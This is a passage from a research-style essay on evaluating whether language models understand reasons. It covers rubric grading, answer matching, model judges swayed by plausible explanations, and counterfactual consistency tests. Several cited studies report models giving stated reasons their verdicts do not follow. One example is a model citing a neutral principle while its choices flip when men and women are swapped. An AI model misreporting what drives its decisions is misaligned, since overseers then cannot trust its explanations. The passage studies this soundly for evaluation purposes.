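The similar scores suggest that the rubrics don't favor either conclusion. But the experts also scored well below the models' average of 72, assuming that Chiu and colleagues used the same scale for both. This gap doesn't show that the models reason better, because they covered many more dilemmas and usually wrote longer answers. The experts' scores do show that a competent short argument can miss nearly half the points on a rubric. If a score of 53 doesn't mean that a philosopher has a poor grasp of moral reasons, it doesn't mean that a model does either.

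The rubrics may also be a poor way to identify the best arguments. The experts wrote weaker arguments about the same dilemmas, imitating a college student and a middle schooler. *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's summary of the paper, reports that the rubrics could separate bad reasoning from good but did not reliably separate medium quality from high. One would expect this if the scores mostly reflect how many considerations an argument mentions, since a student can mention as many as a philosopher but handle them much less well.

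A good but unusual reason is especially likely to go unrewarded. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment* reports that moral answers with high rubric scores are often more alike than one might expect on questions that allow many reasonable views. They may be alike because people really agree about what matters, but also because rubrics may give little credit to reasons their writers didn't think of.

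A tester can find out more by asking follow-up questions. If a model says only that the nurse should refuse because the man hasn't agreed to let the caller know, the tester could ask whether it matters who is calling, or what would happen if hospitals told everyone. The model might then give reasons it had left out. But each question is also a hint, and with enough hints the model only has to recognize the reasons, much as it does in a multiple-choice test.

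## Can another model judge whether a reason is good?

People take a long time to read thousands of written reasons, so testers often have another language model grade them. Only some of these graders see a reference answer. In the nurse item, a grader with a reference only has to decide whether a written reason means the same as "his stay is private, and he hasn't agreed to let the caller know". A grader without one has to work out why the nurse was right to refuse, which takes the same understanding that the test is meant to measure.

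### Matching answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues, who also trained the classifier that picks options without the question, argue that recent models are already good at the easier of these tasks. In answer matching, a model answers a question without seeing any options, and a second model checks only whether the answer means the same as the reference. To compare this with other ways of grading, they used Scott's π, which measures how far two sets of grades agree beyond chance. If P_o is the share of responses on which the grades agree, and *p* and *q* are the shares that each marks correct, then:

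P_e = ((p + q)/2)² + (1 − (p + q)/2)²

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Correcting for chance matters because raw agreement can make a useless grader look good. If 70% of the responses are right, a grader that marks everything correct will agree with the truth 70% of the time, but its π will be −0.18.

The first test used the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems whose answers a program can check exactly. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems, and the table shows how well each method agreed with the program's grades.

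| Method | π |
|---|---|
| Matching to a reference, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Matching to a reference, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| Judging without a reference, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B calls each option true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

DeepSeek-V3 is about 400 times the size of Qwen3 1.7B, but without a reference answer it was a much worse grader. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice and the program disagreed, multiple choice gave credit for a problem that Qwen2.5-7B couldn't solve without options. Judging each option true or false gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But the two methods often gave credit for different problems, so a nearly correct average doesn't show that a method grades individual problems reliably.

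No program can check most answers to MMLU-Pro or GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions. Two of the researchers graded about 800 responses to each test by comparing them with the reference answers. They kept the questions that both thought were specific enough to answer without options and had only one right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. On these, the better matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two graders agreed with each other. Judges without a reference did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged without a reference, over 80% of their errors were wrong answers that they accepted.

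This comparison favors matching somewhat, because the human graders also used matching. But if a question has only one right answer and the reference is correct, matching is the right way to grade the answers.

The choice of method also changed how 17 models ranked. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up when models wrote their own answers, while WizardLM 2 and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output moved down. Using a different matcher didn't change the rankings significantly, so the matcher probably wasn't the cause. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options.

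### Why reasons are harder to match

Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions they considered to find ones with a single right answer. They discarded especially many in law, psychology and history. They would probably have discarded "Why was the nurse right to refuse?" too, since it has more than one good answer. They say their results don't apply to questions like this, and that a test would need a reference for each distinct answer. They add that it may be hard to tell whether two proofs are equivalent. A proof is a reason why something is true, and two people can prove the same theorem in completely different ways.

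A matcher could accept bad reasons as well as reject good ones, as the grader in *AbductionBench* did. Chandak and colleagues told their matchers that a response must contain everything in the reference but may contain more. This makes sense when the reference is "dog" and the response is "Labrador". But suppose a model writes that the nurse refused because the man's stay is private, because nurses are busy and because phone lines cost money. That response contains the reference, so it might pass, although the model evidently can't tell the reason from two irrelevant facts. The researchers didn't test whether a model could fool a matcher with vague answers or several answers at once.

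A reference can still help if the judge treats it as a guide rather than the only acceptable answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compares ways of judging responses to open-ended requests. One method that used a reference was accurate 77.7% of the time, compared with 72.3% for a standard method without one. Another raised average agreement between judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. These gains are useful, but the judges are still well short of the near-perfect grading on MATH.

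### A right answer with part of the reason missing

Even with a reference answer, a grader has to decide how much credit an incomplete reason deserves. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 exam answers. All had the question, the official grading rules and a reference answer.

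Three of the exam answers reached the right result on a company law question but never cited the exception for people acting in good faith, which the result depended on. The grading rules give at most 1 point out of 10 for a right result with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning. They don't specify which description fits an answer that leaves out the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

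Most of the models scored the answers much as the lenient examiners did. Of the 26, 22 gave the three answers an average of at least 5 points. The strictest, GPT-5.4 Nano, averaged 2.33, and no model consistently scored them as low as the strict examiner did. The models gave these scores even though they noticed the problem. The researchers looked most closely at Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, and all three mentioned the missing section every time.

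The three disputed answers explain most of the apparent difference in consistency between the examiners and the models. Krippendorff's α measures agreement among several graders, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Over all 15 answers, α was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models. Without the disputed answers, it was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that model judges reproduce the majority's reading of the rules and miss the minority's. With only three examiners, we can't tell how common the strict view is among people, and all the disputed answers concern one question. Still, a test of reasons should detect answers that reach the right conclusion but leave out a key part of the reason. A tester who chooses the judge that agrees best with most human graders will probably choose one that is lenient on such answers,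 perhaps without realizing it.

### What a plausible explanation does to a judge

Judges without a reference can also be misled by a plausible explanation. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that can interpret images. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was right. GPT-5.4 mini had written the answers, of which 96 were wrong and 84 right. Each answer came either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: a plain justification, the step-by-step reasoning that had led to it, or a deliberately persuasive argument.

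| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Each of the three made judges reject wrong answers about 13 points less often, and the persuasive arguments worked no better than the plain justifications. Judges also rejected fewer right answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points and would barely have shown the change.

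To find out whether the judges had become worse at telling right from wrong or simply readier to accept, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory. Let R_w and R_r be the rates at which a judge rejects wrong and right answers, and let *z* convert a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Then:

d′ = z(R_w) − z(R_r)

c = ½ [z(R_w) + z(R_r)]

A higher *d′* means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower *c* means it accepts more of both. Explanations lowered *c* by about 0.4 on average but didn't clearly change *d′*, so they mainly made the judges more lenient.

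The judges responded to whether an explanation supported the answer. Generic text that could have accompanied any answer made them slightly less willing to accept the answer, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much less willing. But they didn't check the explanations well enough against the image.

Two judges instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% without explanations and between 63.5% and 67.7% with them. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%. Gemini seems to have reacted little to what the explanations said. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but on a second set of questions, about objects in pictures, explanations misled it too.

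Knowing the correct answer only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations for wrong ones. On a set of easy questions, the judges answered 93% correctly themselves, but persuasive explanations still lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be cautious, or to answer the question first, helped on average. But the instruction to be cautious raised one model's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points and slightly lowered another's.

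These judges had to weigh text against a picture, which might make text unusually influential. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, ran a similar experiment without pictures. Qwen3-8B answered only 23% of the factual questions correctly. When the same model judged those answers, it accepted 58% of them when it saw only the answers and 88% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer answers when it saw the reasoning, 19% instead of 43%, and its verdicts became more accurate. But when the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning.

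Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of Qwen's reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, although the answers were the same. Some penalty for wandering off topic might be reasonable, but the position of the sentences also mattered. The same sentences at the end lowered the rate only to 39%.

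In both experiments, the judges assessed answers, with explanations as extra evidence. In a test of reasons, the judge has to assess the explanation itself. If a model writes that the nurse refused because hospitals must first confirm a caller's identity, a judge without a reference has no separate answer to check. Fluent writing could influence judges more in such a test, or less if they examine an explanation more carefully when asked about it directly.

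### Do judges agree with people or only with each other?

Using several judges can help catch such mistakes only if the judges make different ones. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyze 22 European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of expression. Three senior law students and three models then rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had carried out each step of the legal analysis, using the court's reasoning as the reference.

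The model judges agreed with one another much more than the students did, with an α of 0.41 compared with 0.09. But each judge's ratings correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were reliable but not valid, meaning that their ratings were consistent but did not measure what the students' ratings measured.

The α of 0.09 makes the students look more inconsistent than they were. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time on a five-point scale. But most ratings were 4 or 5, so the students would often have been that close by chance, and α discounts agreement expected by chance.

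The same lack of variation also limits how well any judge could have done. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of one student's ratings, which is only a rough approximation, the reliability of the average of three is:

(3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

A judge that perfectly captured whatever the students were jointly measuring would then correlate with their average at only about √0.23, or 0.48. GPT-5.5, the best of the three judges, reached 0.33. The study is therefore a good reason not to treat agreement among judges as proof of accuracy, but weaker evidence that the judges were wrong. Students and judges also ranked the three prompts the researchers tried on GPT-5.4 in the same order, so model judges may be adequate for comparing averages even if they grade single answers poorly.

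The students' ratings were also almost unrelated to whether GPT-5.4 correctly predicted the court's ruling, averaging 4.27 when it was right and 4.20 when it was wrong. Noisy ratings can hide a real connection, but this result is at least a warning against using correct answers as a substitute for grading the reasons.

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), another study of cases from the same court, compared model judges with a single legal expert. The models and the expert assessed whether passages from 30 documents were sufficient to explain how a program had classified each case. The study found at best fair agreement between them, and 30 documents are too few to make even that result dependable.

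### Standing in for a human grader

If people disagree about a grade, a model judge only has to agree with them about as well as another person would. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to 45 solutions to German law exam problems. People wrote 15 of them alone and 15 with help from AI, and models wrote the other 15. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution without knowing its origin. The main model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same 100-point rubric and a reference solution, and was instructed to give comparable credit for defensible alternatives.

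The human grades varied widely. The highest and lowest of the three grades for a solution were 24 points apart on average, with a pass mark of 50. In an earlier experiment by Hufeld, 23 graders marked the same German exam answers, and their highest and lowest grades differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

Nagl and colleagues tested whether the judge could replace a reviewer. They set aside each of the five reviewers in turn and checked whether the judge's grades or that reviewer's grades were closer to those of the other four. To pass, the judge had to do about as well as the reviewer set aside, according to a statistical test, in at least half of the five comparisons. It did so in three comparisons on human-written solutions and in none on model-written solutions. Claude Opus 4.7 also passed on human-written solutions, but all six judges in the study failed on model-written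 ones.

The result of zero overstates how badly the judge did on the model-written solutions. Each reviewer had graded only 7 to 11 of them, so the judge needed a very clear advantage to succeed. It came closer than two of the five reviewers on most of the solutions they had graded, but not by enough to count as a success. The pass on human-written work is also uncertain, because one reviewer more or less changes the success rate by 20 points.

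Other results also suggest that model-written work is harder to judge. GPT-5.4-mini's grades correlated with the average human grade at 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.64 on model-written ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded human-written solutions about 7 points higher than the reviewers did, and model-written ones 18 points higher. This is a serious problem for tests of whether models grasp reasons, because in those tests a model writes everything the judge reads.

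Nagl and colleagues also report that the judge and the reviewers tended to disagree when a solution reached its result by a different route from the reference. The instruction to credit alternatives evidently didn't solve the problem that a reason can be right in many ways. But the judge was harder than the reviewers on solutions that shared many words with the reference, so it wasn't simply rewarding repeated wording.

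### Comparing the errors

A forced-choice test has an exact key, so grading requires no judgment. But the correct answer is among the options, and the model may find it by elimination or through an artifact. When another model does the grading, the model under test can write its own reason without being shown the answer. However, the judge may accept a bad reason because it is well written or because the rubric is poor.

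Suppose a judge accepts a share *a* of good reasons and a share *b* of bad ones. If a model gives good reasons on a share *s* of the items, then:

pass rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

s = (pass rate − b) / (a − b)

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1/k, where k is the number of options, the second formula is the correction for guessing on a forced-choice test. A tester knows k but has to measure *a* and *b* for a judge.

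The averages from Cai and colleagues show how much this matters, although they come from judgments of answers. Without explanations, their judges accepted 76.7% of right answers and 57.6% of wrong ones, so a model that was right half the time would get a pass rate of 67%. With plain justifications, the figures were 87.4% and 70.3%, so the same model would get 79% with no more correct answers. Correcting the score is difficult because *a* and *b* are so close. Dividing by their difference of 0.171 turns a one-point error in the pass rate into an error of almost six points in *s*.

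The value of *b* also depends on which model wrote the reasons. The judge may accept more bad reasons from a more fluent model, which would raise that model's score and could change the ranking. A tester would therefore have to estimate *b* separately for each model, using reasons already identified as bad. This is easiest where there is an exact check, such as testing whether the model's behavior changes when the facts in its reason change.

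Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer-matching scores, so that a model that does well only when another model grades it will arouse suspicion. The same precaution makes sense for reasons, because a model can't write a reason by elimination or use fluent writing to choose among options that someone else wrote. If the two scores were far apart, the tester would have grounds to read the written reasons and look for the cause.

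## Does the model act on the reason it gives?

A grader can tell from reading a model's reason whether it sounds right, but not whether the model acts on it. To find that out, a tester has to change the facts the reason cites and see whether the model's verdict changes accordingly. This is a test of the model's counterfactual consistency.

### Changing the facts

The check has four steps:

1. Ask the model for a verdict on a case and the reason for it.
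2. Change a fact that the reason names and leave the rest of the case alone.
3. Work out what the verdict should now be if the model goes by its reason.
4. Give the model the altered case in a new conversation and compare its verdict with the prediction.

In the nurse's case, a model that cites the man's privacy should change its verdict if he has asked the nurse to tell this caller, but not if the only change is that the nurse is having a quiet night.

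If the model had said that nurses are too busy to chat, the tester would make the opposite predictions. The tester is comparing the model's answers with the reason the model gave, which may be a bad one.

A test needs both edits that should change the verdict and edits that should not. A model that always answers that the nurse should refuse will pass whenever the verdict should stay the same, and a model that reverses its answer after any edit will pass whenever the verdict should change. With equal numbers of each kind of edit, both models score 50%, as BERT did when Niven and Kao added negated claims to the warrant test.

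Testing this also takes several runs, because models don't always answer the same question in the same way. If a model gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, two runs on an identical case will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). For *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one of their examples, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code produces in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30, a difference too large to be due to chance.

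### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind REV, turned this check into two measures in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answers that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there seldom eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answers that it isn't.

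Chen and colleagues call a new question simulatable if a reader can infer the model's answer to it from the explanation. For each explanation, they then calculate:

simulation precision = share of simulatable questions on which the model answers as the reader inferred

simulation generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of simulatable questions

Precision is how often an explanation leads to correct predictions about the model's answers, and generality is how varied those predictions are. A narrow reason such as "This man hasn't agreed to let this caller know" predicts little beyond one phone call. A broader reason such as "Hospital staff shouldn't reveal who is a patient without the patient's consent" also predicts what the model should say about a journalist at the front desk or an employer who writes a letter. This makes it more useful, but it also gives the model more chances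 to contradict itself.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Language models wrote the new questions, and people predicted the models' answers. Precision was between 77% and 84%, compared with 50% for random guessing. To check the method, the researchers made the models defend the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

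Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible the explanations seemed. People rated four explanations of each answer for factual correctness and logic, and the average rank correlation between their ratings and precision was 0.02. Different people's ratings correlated at 0.38, so disagreement about plausibility can't fully explain the result. Each precision score is based on only about six usable questions, which adds noise and pulls the correlation toward zero, but a strong link would probably still have produced more than 0.02. If the result holds more widely, a judge who rewards convincing reasons won't necessarily be rewarding the ones that models act on.

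In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to longer answers, where no reader could predict the exact words. They split each explanation into points and counted how many of the expected points appeared in the model's response to a new case. For GPT-4 Turbo, the share that appeared (precision) was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions.

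The contrast probably exaggerates how much better the model explains its summaries. The researchers asked for general explanations, such as that a summary should include the key event, which most readers would expect of any summary. Only 52 of the 90 new medical cases contained all the patient details that the explanation relied on, and GPT-4 Turbo made errors in 43% of the explanations it split into points. But when the model could see its earlier explanation while answering, precision rose to 1.00, so the measure can detect when a model follows its explanation.

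### What the reason adds to a prediction

A reader can often predict the model's verdict without seeing its reason. Anyone who knows the verdict was that the nurse should refuse might guess that the man's permission would change it. High precision may therefore reflect the reader's common sense, so researchers compare predictions made with and without the reason to see what it contributes.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. Reading GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4% (about 15 more correct predictions in 700), but raised their confidence much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

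Language models gained more from the same kind of explanations. A strong model's predictions improved by about 15 percentage points on average and a weaker model's by about 31. The models could decline to guess when they had too little information, so some of this improvement may come from guessing more often.

More recent models were the subject of Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested 18 of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model judged a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its judgment. Five other models then predicted its judgment of a similar case that differed in at most two respects. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

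normalized gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

A gain of 0 means the reason didn't help, and a gain of 1 means it removed every error. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Random variation in a model's own judgments explains some of the shortfall from 1. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 0.36, a perfect predictor would have reached only 0.78.

The average gain was lowest, at 0.06, on moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. This result is discouraging for tests of moral reasons, though it comes from a single type of dilemma.

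Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 0.36 to 0.32, and the drop was smaller for the other families. The researchers take the difference as evidence that a model has information about itself that outsiders lack. The amount seems modest, since most of the gain came from having *any* sensible explanation of the answer.

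### When a true reason changes nothing

The man's permission should change the verdict only if privacy is the sole objection to telling the caller. If a court has also forbidden the hospital to discuss anyone on his ward, the nurse should refuse even with his permission. A model that had correctly named privacy would then appear to ignore its own reason if it still answered that the nurse should refuse.

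*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies this problem in settings where a computer can calculate the correct decision for every possible combination of facts. It uses seven sets of rules, four for access to software and three for American benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid). In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets over the limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough for a denial. Gemma 4 12B explained the denial by citing the assets alone. This was true, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would still be denied because of the home.

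An explanation has what the study calls recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites could reverse the denial, with everything else left as it was. The applicant must also still be asking for the same thing. When a denial has several sufficient reasons, there is a simple rule:

an explanation is valid if and only if it cites at least one changeable fact from *every* reason

A single reason is therefore enough only if it shares a fact with each of the others. In six of the seven sets of rules, at least 95% of the denials with two or more reasons had no single reason that was enough. These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't measure how often this happens to real applicants.

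Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models. For denials with several reasons, the share of valid explanations depended heavily on the model:

| Models | Valid explanations |
|---|---|
| 11 open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23% to 70% |
| 4 open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44% to 97% |
| 5 frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% to 99% |

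Four open models scored between 40% and 77% at first, and between 89% and 99% when they reasoned at length before explaining. Complicated cases remained a problem, and the frontier models averaged 84% on denials with at least four reasons. All 14 open models that had scored below 90% improved by 14 to 61 percentage points when asked for every rule behind the denial. In many of the original failures, the models may therefore have been able to work out the reasons but left some out of a short note.

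The validity test is also lenient, because an explanation counts as valid if *any* change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, even a change it doesn't suggest. When three of the smaller models had to say exactly what the applicant should change, 25% to 34% of their explanations were valid, but following the advice literally reversed the denial only 17% to 21% of the time.

Three model judges then rated a sample of 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on two separate questions: whether the reasons were true, and whether changing the cited facts would have the intended effect. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

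| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC, "Are the reasons true?" | AUROC, "Would changing these facts work?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Even a perfect judge of truth would have trouble separating valid explanations from invalid ones, because an invalid explanation can cite a true reason. The low scores in the third column therefore don't by themselves show that the judges were careless. But the judges' truth ratings also barely distinguished explanations that cited a rule behind the denial from those that didn't (AUROC of at most 0.56). The judges seem to have approved almost everything. GPT-6 Luna was nearly perfect at judging whether the change would work, so a tester may get much better results from the same judge by asking what would happen if the facts changed.

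The rules made these decisions, so the study shows whether models can explain somebody else's verdict, not whether they act on their own reasons. The same difficulty arises when the verdict is the model's own. To deal with it, a tester can measure two things about each fact:

necessity = how often changing the fact changes the verdict

sufficiency = how often keeping the fact, while removing the others that could vary, preserves the verdict

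Privacy alone is enough reason for the nurse to refuse, although the court order would justify refusing even without it. If the tester removes the court order but doesn't change the man's wishes, a model that relies on privacy should still tell the nurse to refuse.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) applied both measures to models' own decisions. In one task, models chose a financial advisor for each of 100 invented clients and named the three facts about the client, out of 18, that had influenced them most. In 58% of responses, at least one unnamed fact had a higher necessity score than one of the three named facts, and the figure for sufficiency was the same. These figures probably overstate how often the models left out a more influential fact. Pawar and colleagues compared the highest score among the 15 unnamed facts with the lowest among the three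 named ones, and each score came from only three runs, so one unnamed fact scoring high by chance could count as an omission. In the other task, models judged how risky a prompt was. Naming three risks was enough to cover most of those present, and the figures were 26% for necessity and 9% for sufficiency.

### When the answer comes first

A model might settle on an answer before writing a reason for it. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* by interrupting models after each sentence of their reasoning and making them answer at once. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, the answer changed during the reasoning in only 32% of queries. The model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change of answer.

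The average combines very different results across tasks. When Datta and colleagues ignored changes that lasted only a sentence or two, Qwen3-4B kept its first answer on 99% of the questions about which software tool to use and 67% of the multiple-choice questions, but only 24% of the math problems with numerical answers. Reasoning usually changed the answer on those math problems, although about half of the reasoning came after the last change.

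An early answer doesn't make the later explanation false. A person may see immediately that the nurse should refuse but need a minute to say why, and the reason they give may still be why they decided as they did. The extra text may also be a check that confirms the answer. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in precision between explanations that models wrote before answering and those they wrote afterward. The order of writing is a reason for suspicion, but changing the facts tests the explanation more directly.

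### Right reasons and consistent behavior

A reason can be right or wrong, and the model may or may not go by it, which gives four possible combinations.

| Stated reason | Verdicts follow the reason | Verdicts don't follow the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right: the man hasn't agreed to let the caller know | The nurse may answer once he gives permission | The nurse must still refuse after he gives permission |
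| Wrong: nurses are too busy to chat | The nurse may answer on a quiet night | The nurse must still refuse on a quiet night |

If a test checks only consistency, a model can get full marks by giving the reason that nurses are too busy and then accepting that they may tell callers anything on a quiet night. It has reported its reason accurately without understanding why the nurse was right. The tester therefore also has to judge the reason or, better, see how the model responds to changes in the facts that matter.

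A model can also give a defensible reason and not follow it. Mayne and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A preference for sparing the women would explain both choices, but the stated principle can't. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

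A model may accept a reason but fail to recognize that it applies. If it still tells the nurse to refuse after the man has given permission, the tester can ask whether his privacy is still an objection. The model has misunderstood how permission affects privacy if it answers yes, and was probably relying on something else if it answers no but still tells the nurse to refuse. Either failure would count against it on Hills's account, which requires the ability to draw the right conclusion from the reason.

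The last combination, a wrong reason that the model doesn't follow, can hide some understanding, even though it looks like the worst. A model might give the reason that nurses are busy, keep its verdict when the night is quiet, and yet change it when the man gives permission. It would be responding to privacy without saying so, much like the people Sliwa describes who know why something is wrong but can't put it into words. A tester who changed only the facts in the stated reason would miss this.

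Evidence suggests that models can behave systematically while misreporting what drives them. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety and two other attributes. They estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute from its earlier choices. These weights predicted 80% of its choices in new cases. But the attribute the model named as most important matched the one that best explained the predicted choice only 61% of the time. Some mismatches may be minor, since two attributes can matter almost equally, and the weights also mispredicted a fifth of the choices. The models almost never named irrelevant attributes, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so their stated reasons were at least sensible.

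### Bad changes and bad predictions

An apparent inconsistency can be the tester's fault, because a change meant to alter one reason may also introduce another. Limpijankit and colleagues give the example of someone who gets chest pains while exercising. If the altered case adds that the person has started taking a high-caffeine supplement, a model may reasonably recommend giving up the supplement instead of a longer warm-up, even though its first explanation wasn't wrong. In the nurse's case, a tester who makes the caller a worried wife changes both the caller's claim to the information and the likelihood that the man would agree.

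Rewording a story can change the verdict even when the events stay the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, since 4% to 13% of verdicts changed when the models judged the unedited stories again. Retelling the same events from a different point of view altered 24.3%. A tester who rewrites the whole story to add the man's permission may therefore change the verdict even if the permission itself has no effect. It is safer to edit one sentence, and to include a version with an equally large edit that shouldn't affect the verdict.

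A changed case can also be too remote from the original. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. Asking whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill then mostly tests how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. To avoid this, Mayne and colleagues took both cases in each pair from the same real dataset. These pairs are realistic, but when two facts differ at once, it is harder to tell which one the model responded to.

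The person or model making the prediction can be wrong too. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people agreed only moderately about what an explanation implied. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, and people disagreed about whether it showed how the model would compare turtles with sharks. Predictors may also know things that the model doesn't. If a model says that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect it to say that pigs can use them. But a model that mistakenly believes pigs aren't omnivores could say they can't without contradicting itself.

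Explanations can mislead people who are trying to predict a model's answers. Hong and Roth found that some volunteers abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Model judges often repeated the model's first answer, though they did so less after reading its explanation. The type of question affected accuracy far more than the explanation did. Even with explanations, people correctly predicted 84% of the answers when the new question changed a word such as "all" to "some", but only 40% when it reversed an assumption behind the original.

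A tester can reduce these errors by having several people make their predictions before the model answers, and dropping the cases on which they disagree. But the vaguer a reason is, the more cases the tester will have to drop. A model that says only that the nurse should refuse "for ethical reasons" may then get a perfect score on the few obvious cases that remain, so the tester should report the number of dropped cases with the score.

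## Can a better forced-choice test of reasons be built?

The main advantage of a forced-choice test is its exact answer key, and a tester can remove some of the test's faults without giving that up. Many of the remedies come from research on tests for students. Each one addresses only some of the faults, so a good test would have to combine them.

### Four questions with the same four reasons

Suppose four questions share the same four reasons as options, and each reason is right for exactly one question. A model that can't see the question will then average exactly 25%:

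1. The options never change, so the model picks reason *i* with the same probability p_i whichever question is hidden.
2. Each reason is right once, so the expected number of correct picks is p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ = 1 out of 4.

This holds for trained classifiers as well as prompted models, and for any difference in length, style or truth among the reasons. Filtering can't guarantee this. The tester only has to ensure that the order of the options doesn't depend on the key.

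The proof doesn't cover a model that can see the question. Such a model may match words in the question with words in a reason, as InstructGPT probably did on RULE's follow-up questions, which also shared the same options. The four questions should therefore be about nearly the same situation. If one were about a nurse and another about a house fire, the model could pick the right reason from the topic alone.

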